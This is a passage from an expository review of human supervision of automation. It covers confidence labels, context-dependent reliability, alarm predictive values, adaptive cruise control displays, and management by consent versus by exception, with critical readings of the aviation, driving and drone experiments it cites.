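Participants could have done better still by using the confidence ratings. We calculate from the experimenters' programmed distributions that about 14 images in 100 would be rated below 0.5, and that these would include two-thirds of the aid's mistakes. Someone who accepted every verdict with a higher rating and judged the remaining images unaided would have been right nearly 96 percent of the time. Bartlett and McCarley suspect that participants ignored the ratings to save effort.

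The scale was unfamiliar, and nobody explained what 2.14 meant as a probability. But a clearer format does not seem to solve the problem. *No Effect of Cue Format on Automation Dependence* (2019), by the same two researchers, compared likelihood ratios, confidence ratings, and words with and without a visual scale, and found similar performance with all of them.

Price found much the same when people used software to choose a prescription drug plan. None of the confidence displays, including one that used facial expressions, improved trust or performance compared with no display. Price therefore advises designers to test a confidence display against no display before building one, especially since accurate confidence figures are hard to produce.

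### What the label changed in the vehicle task

The 2024 vehicle experiment in *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* tested a simpler label. Of its 131 students, 67 received recommendations labeled "highly confident" or "somewhat confident". They learned in training that these labels meant 90 percent and 60 percent confidence, and the labels were accurate. Each block of 100 missions had 50 at each confidence level.

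Although the labels made no overall difference, the students did respond to them.

| | "Somewhat confident" | "Highly confident" |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted (hit rate) | 0.87 | 0.91 |
| Wrong advice rejected (correct rejection rate) | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Sensitivity (d′) | 1.87 | 1.80 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.23 | −0.53 |
| Time for a correct decision | 12.0 seconds | 10.3 seconds |

Labels showing lower confidence made the students slower and warier, but the extra time does not seem to have helped them tell good advice from bad, as the small difference in sensitivity was not significant. The experimenters had hoped that these labels would lead people to consult the charts of the software's reasoning, making the charts more useful when they mattered most, but they found no sign of this.

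On highly confident missions, the students' wariness made them slightly less accurate than if they had accepted all 50 recommendations in each block. They caught about three of the five wrong recommendations but rejected about four of the 45 good ones. By the formula for the most accurate bias, the best c on these missions is about −1.22, which means trusting the automation far more than the students did. On the "somewhat confident" missions, the best c is −0.22, almost exactly the students' actual value. Where a wrong recommendation could cause a collision, catching three errors would be well worth rejecting four good recommendations.

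The labels probably helped less than the pilots' graph because "somewhat confident" advice was still right 60 percent of the time. Rejecting all of it would have hurt the students' performance, so they could benefit from the labels only by working out the answer themselves. They also had no second task, so any time the labels saved was less useful to them.

### What an ideal user would catch

Suppose someone uses these labels as the attention argument recommends. Of 100 recommendations, 50 are marked 90 percent sure, and five of these are wrong. The other 50 are marked 60 percent sure, and 20 are wrong. The person accepts the first group unchecked and works out the second group alone with 83 percent accuracy, about what the students managed in practice without the software.

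| Strategy | Right choices out of 100 | Wrong recommendations caught, out of 25 | Missions worked out alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 75 | 0 | 0 |
| Work out everything alone | 83 | About 21 | 100 |
| Accept the confident advice and work out the rest | 86.5 | About 17 | 50 |

People make the most correct choices with the confidence labels, and do half the work. But they catch fewer errors than someone who ignores the software, and they catch none of the five errors labeled confident. A designer who measured only accuracy and workload would miss this problem.

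The calculation assumes that people working unaided are equally accurate on all missions. That is plausible in this experiment because the researchers assigned the labels at random within the sets of correct and wrong recommendations. But in real work, cases that are hard for software are often hard for people too. If the person were right on 70 percent of the doubtful cases and 96 percent of the others, working everything out alone would still give 83 right choices, but following the labels would give only 80.

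Pharmer and colleagues built this link between confidence and difficulty into their ship-steering experiment. On the hardest problems, where the two possible turns were almost equally safe, the aid showed confidence of 65 to 69 percent and was wrong 41 percent of the time. On the easiest, it showed 75 to 80 percent and was never wrong. The displayed confidence differed by only about ten percentage points while the actual reliability differed by 41, which gave people little reason to treat the cases differently. Participants followed 61 percent of the wrong recommendations when they saw these figures and 51 percent when they did not. With 56 participants and only eight wrong recommendations each, that difference could easily be due to chance.

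The ideal user also works out the doubtful cases without being swayed by the advice. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) gives a reason to doubt that people can do this. The experimenters gave people 122 questions because an AI model had low confidence in its answers to them, and the model was wrong on 76. Seeing the model's top two answers made people much more accurate on the questions it had got right, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy on those it had got wrong. This imbalance did not appear when people answered smaller parts of each question without seeing the model's answers. A designer who uses low confidence to decide when a person should check might therefore do better to hide the advice until that person has made a judgement.

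### Errors made with high confidence

A confidence display can reveal a failure only if confidence falls when the automation is wrong. Confidence can reflect only what the automation measures. The navigation device in Price's example bases its confidence on satellites, signals and the age of its maps. A road that closed this morning affects none of these, so the device would show high confidence while directing a driver into the closure.

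Several of the failures described earlier are of this kind. The robotic arm followed its line into the table because its coordinates were wrong, and a confidence figure based on how closely it was following the line would have been high. A collision-avoidance system that has not detected a fishing boat has no data that would lower its confidence in a turn towards it. In such cases a confidence display could do harm by giving the operator a reason not to check.

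Software that learns from examples can also give misleading confidence figures. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people answering questions with AI help, cites 2017 work by Guo and colleagues showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, so they are often wrong when their confidence is high and can be right when it is low. Designers can adjust the figures to match past results, but the adjusted figures may not be accurate in new conditions.

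None of these experiments tested a first failure of the advice itself. Even the most accurate aid, Bartlett and McCarley's, was wrong on seven images in 100, and participants received feedback after every image. Suppose instead that an aid makes 10,000 recommendations, of which ten are wrong, and marks 100 as doubtful. If eight of the ten errors are among those 100, an operator who examines them closely could catch most of the errors with very little work. But if the errors come from bad data that the aid treats as valid, the doubtful group may contain none of them.

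Even in the favourable case, 92 of the 100 doubtful recommendations would be right. An operator would usually check about a dozen before finding the first error, and by then might have started treating low confidence as another false alarm.

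## Telling operators where the automation is unreliable

Automation has context-dependent reliability when its reliability changes with identifiable conditions, such as weather or type of task. Operators who know which conditions make it unreliable have a reason to check it even when it has not detected a problem. For example, a driver who knows that navigation devices are unreliable near roadworks can see cones and realize that the road ahead is closed, even if the device indicates full confidence in the route.

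### Why an average misleads

Suppose software that identifies aircraft from camera images is right 98 percent of the time in clear weather and 60 percent of the time in fog, and that a tenth of cases occur in fog.

| Weather | Cases | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 900 | 882 | 18 |
| Fog | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| All | 1,000 | 942 | 58 |

The software is right 94.2 percent of the time overall, but this average doesn't match its accuracy in either condition. An operator who relies on the average will check too little in fog, where errors are about seven times as common as it suggests. The average also depends on the local weather. At a site with fog in 30 percent of cases, the same software would be right only 86.6 percent of the time.

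Operators who know that the automation makes more errors in fog can find many more of them with the same number of checks. An operator checking 100 cases would find about six errors by choosing cases at random, but 40 by choosing foggy ones.

This pattern is probably common. Fan, Oh and colleagues (2008) note in *The influence of agent reliability on trust in human-agent collaboration* that many failures of real automation are systematic. Many experiments instead make errors occur at random, so participants can't learn which conditions lead to them.

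Operators do not always adjust to differences in reliability. In *Detecting automation failures in a simulated supervisory control environment* (2019), 96 people monitored several automated displays that were 70, 85 or 95 percent reliable. Eye tracking showed that they divided their attention roughly equally among the displays, although the least reliable one made six times as many errors as the most reliable. They were also about two and a half times as likely to overlook the automation's misses as its false alarms.

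Designers can explain to operators before they start work which conditions make the automation unreliable, show them continuously how close it is to its limits, or warn them when it reaches one.

### Explaining the conditions beforehand

People are especially bad at catching automation's failures when its reliability is constant. In one experiment, 24 people used a flight simulation in which they tracked a target, managed fuel and watched four engine gauges. Automation corrected most abnormal gauge readings, and participants had ten seconds to correct any it missed.

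For one group, the automation always corrected 14 of every 16 faults. These people caught the smallest share of the automation's failures and went longest between looks at the gauges. Other groups had automation that alternated between this level and a much lower one, and they caught more failures even when their automation was as reliable as the first group's. Each group had only six people.

In *The impact of context-related reliability on automation failure detection and scanning behaviour*, Bagheri and Jamieson (2004) told participants how the automation's reliability depended on context. When reliability was constant and high, these participants caught significantly more automation failures than people in earlier experiments who had not been told this. They also seemed to divide their attention more efficiently, which Bagheri and Jamieson attribute to a better understanding of the automation.

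This gain is encouraging because people usually do worst in this situation. But the informed and uninformed participants came from different experiments, so something other than the information may explain part of the gain. Results on this task do vary between experiments. The experiment with 24 people closely copied an earlier one but got a different result for how well people catch the failures of automation that is constantly unreliable.

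A driving-simulator experiment with 47 people tested a similar briefing for automated cars. The experimenters told about half that glare from large white surfaces, such as the side of a truck, could confuse the sensors and make the car pull over. This group also experienced such a stop in practice. The others learned only that the car would switch to a safe mode if it malfunctioned.

During the main drive, some people in each group experienced a malfunction. Average trust among those who had not been briefed fell from 5.60 to 5.13 on a seven-point scale and then recovered, while trust among those who had been briefed barely changed, from 5.75 to 5.67. The briefing did not significantly lower people's trust before the drive, so designers need not assume that telling users about a weakness will put them off.

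However, the experiment does not show that a briefing helps people handle failures. The car signalled the malfunction and stopped safely by itself, so drivers did not have to notice the problem or intervene. Steady trust is also not always desirable. A driver who knows about the glare should trust the car less when a white truck is alongside, and an overall trust rating cannot show whether that happens.

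### Making the limits visible

A briefing relies on the operator to remember the conditions in which the automation is unreliable and recognise them in time. A continuous display can show how close the automation is to its limits. In *Making adaptive cruise control (ACC) limits visible*, Seppelt and Lee (2006) designed one for adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to keep a set gap behind the vehicle in front.

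The system in their simulator had two main weaknesses. It could use only a third of the car's braking power, and heavy rain could stop its radar from detecting the vehicle ahead. Drivers often misjudge such limits. Seppelt and Lee cite a 1995 study by Nilsson in which drivers approaching a stationary queue did not intervene, because they believed the cruise control could handle the situation.

The braking limit is easy to calculate. The distance a car needs to slow to the speed of the vehicle ahead is:

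distance = closing speed² ÷ (2 × deceleration)

Seppelt and Lee's system could slow the car by at most about 2.75 metres per second every second. Suppose the car is travelling at 30 metres per second and comes up behind a vehicle travelling at 15. The system needs a gap of 15² ÷ 5.5, or about 41 metres, to slow to that vehicle's speed. If the gap is shorter, only harder braking by the driver can prevent a collision.

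A driver braking twice as hard as the system can would need about 20 metres. If the warning came at exactly 41 metres and the car held its speed until the driver braked, the driver would have only about 1.4 seconds to react. A continuous display lets the driver see the margin shrinking before it reaches zero.

The display was a yellow shape on a small dashboard screen. It moved down as the following gap shortened, grew taller as a collision came closer, and widened as the closing speed rose. The shape was a triangle like a yield sign while the car was gaining on the one in front or matching its speed, and became a trapezoid when the car in front pulled away. Dashed lines marked the limit of the system's braking. The yellow faded towards grey in rain, and the shape froze whenever the radar lost the car in front.

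Seppelt and Lee tested the display with 24 drivers, half of whom had it. Each driver made four 20-minute trips, two with the cruise control available and two without. The car in front sometimes braked harder than the system could handle in heavy traffic, and the radar sometimes failed in rain. Drivers could switch the cruise control on and off as they liked, and they answered spoken questions about restaurants while driving.

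In traffic, drivers with the display braked faster when the cruise control reached its limit, and about equally fast regardless of how severe the failure was. Drivers without it took longer to brake as the failures got worse. There were no collisions with the display and five without it. Seppelt and Lee report this difference as statistically significant, but their test treats each collision as independent, and one driver could have had several.

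Both groups used the cruise control about equally often while it was working properly, so the benefit did not come from avoiding the automation. Drivers with the display also answered the restaurant questions faster and no less accurately. The difference in speed was significant in the rain trips (2.9 seconds compared with 4.1). The display seems to have made it easier to keep track of the car in front, even though it gave drivers another screen to look at.

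Late interventions remained common with the display. Seppelt and Lee classed each time a driver took over from the cruise control as safe or unsafe, based on the gap and the time left before a collision. In traffic, 34 of 49 takeovers were unsafe with the display, compared with 31 of 40 without it. The display's advantage was clearer in early takeovers. Eight takeovers with the display and two without it belonged to a group in which drivers switched the system off before the hardest braking began.

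### Why the display did not help in rain

In rain, the display made no significant difference to how drivers responded to failures, partly because they could see the rain for themselves. Many switched the cruise control off early, so they experienced few radar failures. Across both groups, 41 of 74 takeovers in rain were safe, compared with 24 of 89 in traffic. The rain does not explain the whole difference, because the car in front also slowed more gradually in the rain trips, which gave drivers more time.

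The display also showed this weakness poorly. The useful sign of a radar failure was the frozen shape, but Seppelt and Lee think the fading colour hid it. A frozen shape is also easy to mistake for a vehicle holding a safe, steady distance.

A display of the automation's limits is more precise when a definite event causes the failure. If the car in front brakes harder than the cruise control can, the driver's car will get too close, and the driver can see why. Heavy rain only makes a radar failure more likely, so a driver who knows about this limit may still not know whether the radar has lost the vehicle ahead at this moment.

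Switching the automation off does not remove the danger either. Drivers who knew the radar was unreliable had good reason to take control, but at the height of the rain they could still see only 10 metres ahead. Slowing down or leaving a larger gap may be a more useful response to a known weakness.

Both groups of drivers were also slow to return to the cruise control as conditions improved. In both rain and traffic, they used it less during failures in the second half of a bad spell than during equally severe failures in the first half. Operators may therefore need to know when the automation becomes reliable again, as well as when it becomes unreliable.

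### Continuous displays and warnings

Seppelt and Lee suggest that informing drivers may work better than warning them. Their experiment supports informing drivers but doesn't show that it works better than a warning, because the drivers without the display had no warning either. A well-timed warning might also have prevented the five collisions.

The case for warnings is that drivers can ignore them until they are needed. Continuous displays require drivers to keep looking, and Seppelt and Lee's drivers had unusually good reason to look because the cruise control could fail up to 44 times in a single trip. In ordinary driving, failures are far rarer and drivers rely on the system more, so Seppelt and Lee think their experiment may underestimate the benefit of continuous displays. It could also overestimate the benefit, because a driver who has never seen the cruise control fail has little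 reason to look at the display. The experiment did not separate the first failure from later ones.

Warnings can also affect trust. In another simulator experiment, with 31 people, an automated car asked drivers to take over when it reached a limit. Trust dipped after the first request and then recovered. After the second request, trust was still falling at the last measurement, so the experiment couldn't show whether that loss would last.

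A system can warn the operator only if it can detect that it has reached a limit. Software can calculate when a car needs more braking than the cruise control can supply. Warning that the radar has missed a vehicle is much harder, because an undetected vehicle and an empty road may produce the same signal.

### Disclosing how reliable an alarm is

An alarm's overall reliability is also an average. It combines the share of alarms that are true (the positive predictive value) with the share of silences that are correct (the negative predictive value).

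Suppose that 20 cases in 1,000 are dangerous, and that an alarm detects 95 percent of them but also sounds in 5 percent of safe cases. It gives 19 true alarms and 49 false ones, and stays silent in 931 safe cases and one dangerous one. The alarm is right in 95 percent of all cases, but only 28 percent of its alarms are true, while 99.9 percent of its silences are correct. An operator who knows only the 95 percent figure will be puzzled by all the false alarms and may stop responding to alarms. An operator who also knows the other two figures can treat each alarm as a reason to look and safely leave most silent cases unchecked.

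Schuler (2024), in *Navigating Imperfect Automation*, pooled earlier experiments and found that people treat alarms and silences differently. The more often either signal was correct, the more often people relied on it without checking. People checked more when the automation performed worse.

Schuler asked 125 people to do a tracking task and look for threats in images with the help of an imperfect alarm. The reliability of its alarms and silences differed among five groups. Participants received feedback on each trial and used it to adjust to alarms and silences separately. They also accepted somewhat lower accuracy in finding threats so they could focus more on tracking.

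In a further experiment, Schuler told some participants, but not others, how likely the alarm was to be right. Those who were told adjusted only slightly faster. Disclosure may therefore add little where people quickly learn the outcome of every decision. It could help more in jobs where people discover weeks later, or never, that the alarm failed to sound, but the experiment did not test this.

Accurate information about an aid is also wasted if people don't act on it. *Leaving money on the table* (2025) compared the performance of 127 people using a diagnostic aid with the best they could have achieved with it. They consistently fell short, and they used aids less efficiently as the aids became more useful. Telling operators that software is right 98 percent of the time in clear weather may save them less effort than they would expect from that figure.

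### When conditions are a better guide than confidence

Showing a confidence level for each recommendation can reduce how much the operator has to check, because some cases in fog are more doubtful than others. In the aircraft example, an operator who knows only that the software is unreliable in fog has to check all 100 cases to find the 40 errors. If the software could mark 50 of those cases as doubtful, and these included 36 of the errors, the operator would find 36 errors by checking half as many cases.

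That advantage disappears if fog makes the software wrong without lowering its confidence. The operator can still see the fog through the window, so they have a reason for doubt that doesn't come from the software. Information about conditions is therefore most valuable when the operator can observe the condition themselves and the software's confidence is poorly calibrated in it.

Operators also often know the conditions in advance. A control centre that expects fog at six in the morning can schedule more staff or switch to another system. A confidence figure appears only with the recommendation, which is too late to do either.

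Telling operators where the automation is unreliable helps only if they have a more accurate alternative. If fog reduces an operator's own accuracy to 55 percent, overruling software that is right 60 percent of the time will lead to more errors. The operator would need another source of information, such as radar.

Like confidence labels, telling operators where the automation is unreliable can lead them to miss errors where it seems dependable. An operator who checks only the foggy cases misses all 18 clear-weather errors. If an error in clear weather could cause a collision, the operator should still check some clear-weather cases.

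### Conditions that nobody foresaw

Designers can brief operators only about known weaknesses, and they discover some only after the system is in use. In one form of this problem, which Tan and colleagues call silent reliability degradation, the automation becomes less reliable with no explicit sign of the change. Operators have to infer the drop from a few scattered errors, some of them due to chance, while they keep working.

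Telling operators the conditions in which automation is known to be unreliable could make failures in other conditions harder to catch, because operators may assume that it is reliable everywhere else. For example, an operator who has learned to check the automation in fog may check it less on a clear day and miss a failure caused by a different weakness. The participants in Bowden and colleagues' experiment who missed the unhighlighted conflict may have made a similar assumption.

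Occasional random checks can help, but they find rare weaknesses slowly. Suppose an airline repaints its fleet, and the software is right only 60 percent of the time for the repainted aircraft, which make up 1 percent of cases. That adds about four errors per 1,000 cases. An operator who checks one case in 20 would find one of these errors in every 5,000 cases on average. A single error would not show that the paint was the cause, and finding three would take about 15,000 cases.

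Pooling records from many operators would shorten the search, since a systematic failure will recur wherever the same condition does. Once investigators have identified the condition, they can add it to the training or the display. Operators who encounter it before then need some way to check the automation's answer without knowing why it might be wrong. The vertical display in Trapsilawati's experiments is one example.

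## Requiring the operator's consent

Operators who trust the automation may not look at any of the displays described so far. Requiring consent is meant to solve this by making the automation wait for their decision.

Under management by consent, the automation proposes an action and carries it out only if the operator approves. Under management by exception, it acts unless the operator intervenes. Management by exception began as a business idea. In 1911, Frederick Taylor recommended that managers read only short summaries pointing out unusually good and bad results, and leave the rest to others (Dekker and Woods, *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, 1999).

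The two arrangements differ most when the operator does nothing. Suppose the conflict-resolution aid proposes a climb while the controller is busy with other traffic. Under management by consent, the aircraft stays on course and the original conflict remains, whereas under management by exception it climbs, perhaps into the path of a third aircraft. Requiring consent therefore guards against wrong actions that the operator has not noticed, but it also delays correct ones until the operator responds.

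### What the operator approves

In the strictest form of consent, the operator approves each action. With a timed veto, the automation announces an action and carries it out unless the operator stops it in time, so this is a form of management by exception rather than consent. *Automation and Accountability in Decision Support System Interface Design* gives the example of the Patriot missile system, whose operators had ten seconds to veto the computer's solution, using displays that were confusing and often wrong.

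Operators can also consent to switching the automation on. A driver who turns on cruise control approves it once, not each change of speed. The driver then has to supervise a system that acts by itself, and could lose track of it just as easily as if it had switched itself on.

### The case for consent

Charles Billings, who helped create the confidential system American pilots use to report safety problems, argued for cockpit automation that leaves people in command. Dekker recalls in *Human-centred automation for ATM* that Billings held nobody can be responsible for a system without full authority over it. A captain is responsible for the whole flight, so on this view the automation should need the captain's agreement before doing anything important.

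The crash of an Airbus A300 at Nagoya in 1994 shows what can happen when pilots lack that authority. *Identifying and Mitigating the Risks of Cockpit Automation* (Olson, 2001) describes how the copilot accidentally engaged the mode for abandoning a landing. The autopilot then trimmed the nose up while the pilots tried to continue their descent. They did not realise what it was doing and could not override it by pushing against the controls. The aircraft stalled, and 264 people died. A request to confirm the change of mode would at least have shown them that the autopilot was set to abandon the landing.

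Requiring consent might also help operators stay aware of what is happening. Having to decide gives them a reason to check the proposal, and the generation effect may help them remember it. A request for approval also identifies the system that is about to act. Nothing in the cockpit did this for the pilots in the 737 MAX crashes.

However, the right to refuse a proposal does little to protect an operator who cannot judge it. Olson points out that a decision aid can take over a pilot's authority in practice if its reasoning is too complex for the pilot to assess. In one study of a flight-planning aid, pilots were free to reject its suggestions but often followed risky ones when the aid had not considered where dangerous weather was heading.

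### Does approving involve checking?

The argument for consent assumes that people examine a proposal before approving it, and that they recognise an error when they do:

share of errors caught = share of wrong proposals examined × share of errors recognised when examined

Requiring operators to answer every proposal doesn't guarantee that they will examine it or recognise an error in it. Suppose the automation makes 1,000 proposals, of which ten are wrong, and the operator examines 40 percent of them and recognises three-quarters of the errors in those. The operator will catch about three of the ten errors, despite answering all 1,000 proposals. Examining every proposal for ten seconds would catch seven or eight errors but take nearly three hours. Since approval is the right answer 99 times in 100, the operator could easily start approving proposals out of habit.

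Several of the display experiments described earlier used management by consent. Trapsilawati's controllers could accept or reject each manoeuvre, but without the vertical display their performance still dropped sharply when the aid first failed. Students in the 2024 vehicle experiment had to choose a plan on every mission, and they still accepted about seven of every 25 wrong recommendations. Consent therefore did not prevent every error. It may have prevented some, but neither experiment included automation that acted without approval for comparison.

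### What pilots approved by mistake

Olson and Sarter (2001), in *Management by consent in human-machine systems*, studied how consent breaks down. They had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents while responding to clearances (instructions from air traffic control). They had in mind future cockpits that would receive clearances as digital messages and could load them directly into the aircraft's computers. Each descent contained a different conflict that gave the pilot a reason to refuse the proposed action or intervene.

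*Informed consent in distributed cognitive systems* (1999), an earlier paper by the same researchers, explains the two kinds of conflict. In a goal conflict, the clearance is unsuitable. It might violate another restriction on the flight, or be an instruction to "descend" to an altitude above the aircraft. In an implementation conflict, the clearance is suitable but the automation carries it out in a way the pilot does not expect, by doing too much, too little or something different.

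Pilots often missed the conflicts, especially under time pressure, and so failed to stop the automation. They did particularly badly on implementation conflicts, and were most likely to miss one when the automation did more than they expected.

Olson gives an example of automation doing too much. On some aircraft, when a pilot enters a new landing runway, the flight computer also deletes the altitude restrictions for the descent. This makes sense if the aircraft will now approach from the opposite direction. But if the new runway is parallel to the old one, controllers still expect the pilot to obey the restrictions. A pilot checking the change will see the correct runway and may have no reason to look for the missing altitudes, which are the only evidence of the error, as the missing storm was on the Recommender's chart.

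Olson and Sarter attribute the missed conflicts partly to poor feedback from the automation and partly to pilots' difficulty in predicting what it would do. A pilot without a clear expectation has little to compare the proposal with. Olson also cites a simulator study in which nearly a quarter of the pilots who opened the page that revealed an error still missed it, because the page was cluttered with similar-looking numbers.

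Time pressure makes this worse because people consider less information and tend to stick with their first strategy. In 1995 the crew of a 757 approaching Cali, Colombia, accepted a late change to a more direct approach. They meant to fly to a beacon called Rozo but entered "R", which the computer matched to a different beacon near Bogotá. The aircraft began an almost complete turn, and the crew took nearly a minute to realise it was off course. It then hit a mountain. The pilots had given the instruction themselves, so their authority over the automation was not enough to make them check what it would do.

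When a system enters clearances for pilots, they can lose a chance to notice that a clearance is wrong. Olson describes a 1999 simulator study, apparently the same experiment, in which some pilots had a system that loaded clearances automatically. These pilots knew less about the aircraft's current state and were less likely to notice a clearance to "descend" to a higher altitude. When the aircraft climbed, some responded late or started looking for a fault in the autopilot. Approving numbers already on the screen probably takes less thought than entering them.

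In *Supporting Coordination in Widely Distributed Cognitive Systems* (1999), Olson reports that pilots detected conflicts poorly both when they had high trust in air traffic control and when they had low trust in the automation. Wariness alone therefore does not seem to make consent effective, and an operator also needs to know what to look for.

These results probably understate how often experienced pilots would miss a rare error, since every descent contained a conflict, which gave pilots reason to become suspicious. Still, they show that requiring consent can fail as a safeguard even when professionals give it. The pilots did not try management by exception, so the results do not show whether it would work better.

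### Why stepping in is difficult

Under management by exception, operators have less to do when all is well, but they have to decide for themselves when to intervene. Dekker and Woods studied this problem in the 1990s, when planners were proposing free flight. Under that system, pilots would choose their own routes and keep clear of one another, and controllers would step in only when necessary.

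In the study that Dekker and Woods describe most fully, four working controllers, a pilot and an airline dispatcher studied the proposed rules, then gathered around a picture of a future radar screen to handle an emergency together. An aircraft close to a stream of rush-hour traffic had lost its radio just after its crew reported starting to climb, and it might also have stopped reporting its altitude correctly. Nobody knew its altitude, or whether it would land at the nearest airport or continue to its home base.

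One controller suggested immediately taking control of all the incoming aircraft and spacing them five miles apart. Another objected that this would be "a mad scramble", and a third thought the spacing might be twice what was needed. The group then considered having every pilot announce each manoeuvre in advance, but this would overwhelm a controller already dealing with an emergency. Taking control of only the leading aircraft could make matters worse, because the controller would not know what the pilots behind them would do. A general warning would help little when nobody knew where the silent aircraft was going.

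The controllers never agreed on a plan. One eventually asked whether they had to do anything, and another suggested that the incoming pilots could see the danger better on their own collision-avoidance displays.

Dekker and Woods say that an air traffic controller deciding when to intervene faces a double bind. A controller who steps in early has little evidence to justify taking authority away from pilots. The controller also doesn't yet know which aircraft the problem will affect, and so has to restrict many of them, which slows traffic and adds work. A controller who waits has better evidence but less time, and may have to give detailed orders to a few aircraft while the situation is getting worse.

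Experience may not solve the problem. If a controller steps in early and nothing happens, nobody can tell whether the intervention was necessary. Controllers might therefore become less cautious until a near miss frightens them, then intervene early again for a while.

Part of the difficulty is that a supervisor who notices a problem must also judge whether the people or machines already handling it will cope before deciding whether to intervene. Dekker and Woods cite a 1976 report on newly automated steel plants, where supervisors could not tell whether the automation was correcting a fault or how their own actions would interfere, and often let faults get worse.

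Designers who use an alarm to tell the operator when to take over still face the dilemma when they choose its threshold. If the alarm sounds early, the operator may see no reason to act, and if it sounds late, there may be too little time. Dekker and Woods recommend that the automation instead show when it is having increasing difficulty and why, so that the operator can look into the problem before taking over.

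The China Airlines incident mentioned earlier shows why this could help. As Olson describes it, the aircraft slowed after an engine failed, and the autopilot used more and more force to keep the wings level. The crew could not easily see how much force it was using. When they switched it off, the force they needed to hold the aircraft level surprised them, and the aircraft lost 30,000 feet before they recovered.

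The controllers' discussion shows the dilemma but not how often it would arise. They were discussing still pictures with no time limit, and the agents they supervised were pilots, not machines. Dekker and Woods did not test consent as an alternative. A controller who had to approve every manoeuvre would know more about the traffic but would also have to do much of the routine work that free flight was supposed to remove.

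### Comparing consent with other arrangements

In 2002 Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared manual control, management by consent and management by exception. People supervised up to four simulated uninhabited aircraft, and the experimenters varied the accuracy of the decision aid. Cummings and Mitchell report in *Operator Scheduling Strategies in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs* that management by consent led to significantly better results than manual control, and produced the best performance and situation awareness of the three. The results for management by exception were mixed.

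This study is the most direct evidence that consent can be a good compromise, but a later study by Ruff and other colleagues found no difference. Cummings and Mitchell also point out that neither study separated the jobs involved, such as choosing a route and managing the mission. It is therefore hard to know which decisions benefited from the operator's approval.

Cummings and Mitchell's experiment included a timed veto. Twelve people, most with some military, pilot or drone experience, each supervised four simulated aircraft attacking targets on a tight schedule. Three people used each of the four versions of the software. In the most automated version, the aircraft armed and fired their weapons unless the operator stopped them, and a warning appeared up to 30 seconds before each action. Commanders sometimes cancelled a target by text message, so an operator who missed the message or didn't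 connect it with the warning could let an aircraft destroy that target.

Participants destroyed seven wrong targets when the mission changed frequently and one when it changed less often. Those with the veto made more of these errors than people using the two intermediate versions, and Cummings and Mitchell suspect complacency. But people using the least automated version also made more errors than those with the intermediate versions, and complacency about automatic firing cannot explain their mistakes because they had to fire every weapon themselves. With so few participants, none of the differences between versions was statistically significant.

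Cummings and Mitchell also found that the version they considered closest to management by consent produced the worst overall performance when the mission changed frequently. This version predicted busy periods and suggested moving the times of attacks to spread out the work. Participants became preoccupied with future problems and asked for too many delays, which gave them more to manage. The result is a useful warning about scheduling advice, but it is a poor test of consent because participants still armed and fired weapons by hand instead of approving the software's proposals to do so.

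### Army pilots who chose when to hand over

The US Army has tested whether pilots do better when they choose to switch automation on. *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation* (Vogl, Atchley and colleagues, 2025) studied 24 Army aviators who averaged about 2,600 flight hours. On a desktop simulator, the pilots did four tasks at once. They kept a moving circle on a target, managed fuel, set radio frequencies after hearing their call sign, and pressed buttons when lights came on.

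The software estimated each pilot's workload from the combination of tasks in progress. When the estimate rose above a threshold, the software picked the task whose automation should help most, and when the estimate fell too low, it picked a task to return to the pilot. With voluntary handoffs, the software used a coloured switch to suggest the change, and the pilot decided whether to make it. With forced handoffs, the software made the change and the pilot could not reverse it.

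The experimenters also varied the display. In the transparent version, an extra panel showed the pilot's estimated workload and the thresholds for switching automation on and off, and gave the pilot some influence over how the software made decisions. In the opaque version, pilots saw only the automation switching on and off. Every pilot spent ten minutes with each combination of display and handoff. The experimenters occasionally froze the simulator to test the three parts of situation awareness: perception, comprehension and projection (anticipation).

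Vogl and colleagues measured effect sizes with η², the share of the relevant variation in scores that a factor explains. Voluntary handoffs had a large effect on the combined measures of awareness (η² = 0.58), mostly because they preserved comprehension. Vogl and colleagues also concluded that transparent displays raised workload (η² = 0.35) and that opaque displays with voluntary handoffs gave the best results overall. They recommend making that combination the default, with explanations available on demand and forced handoffs reserved for emergencies such as an imminent collision.

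The published averages support the conclusion about comprehension, but not all the conclusions about displays.

| Average result | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perception (0 to 1) | 0.62 | 0.51 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Comprehension (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
| Projection (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
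| Score on the lights task | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Score on the radio task | 47.7 | 61.7 | 40.8 | 76.7 |
| Self-rated workload (out of 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

The claim that transparency raised workload rests on a combined analysis of ten measures. Only two, multitasking efficiency and the score on the lights task, differed significantly between displays when tested separately, but pilots averaged better on both with the transparent display. Vogl and colleagues reversed these scores for their analysis so that higher numbers meant more workload, which makes the direction of the difference easy to misread. Pilots' own workload ratings hardly differed between displays.

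The text says that opaque displays improved projection, but the averages contradict this too. Unless the table is wrong, transparent displays with voluntary handoffs did at least as well overall as the combination that Vogl and colleagues recommend. The experiment is therefore weak evidence for hiding information from pilots.

The evidence for voluntary handoffs is stronger. Comprehension was higher with either display when pilots had a choice, and so were scores on the radio task. Being asked to choose did not significantly increase workload. But perception, another part of awareness, was somewhat lower with voluntary handoffs.

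Some of the gain in comprehension may come from the questions used to measure it. One question was which tasks had been automated during the previous round, and a pilot who had switched the automation on could answer it more easily. That knowledge is useful, but it does not show that the pilot would recognise a mistake. Voluntary handoffs also let pilots keep or take back a task, so being in control may have helped more than being asked for approval.

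The pilots consented only to having the software take over or return a whole task. They did not approve each fuel transfer or radio setting. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about whether people check individual actions before approving them.

The study also did not test recovery from an automation failure. The software was designed to score a steady 80 percent on three of the tasks and 85 percent on tracking, and to make some mistakes, such as choosing the wrong radio channel. But it never broke down after a period of perfect operation, and Vogl and colleagues did not measure whether pilots caught its mistakes.

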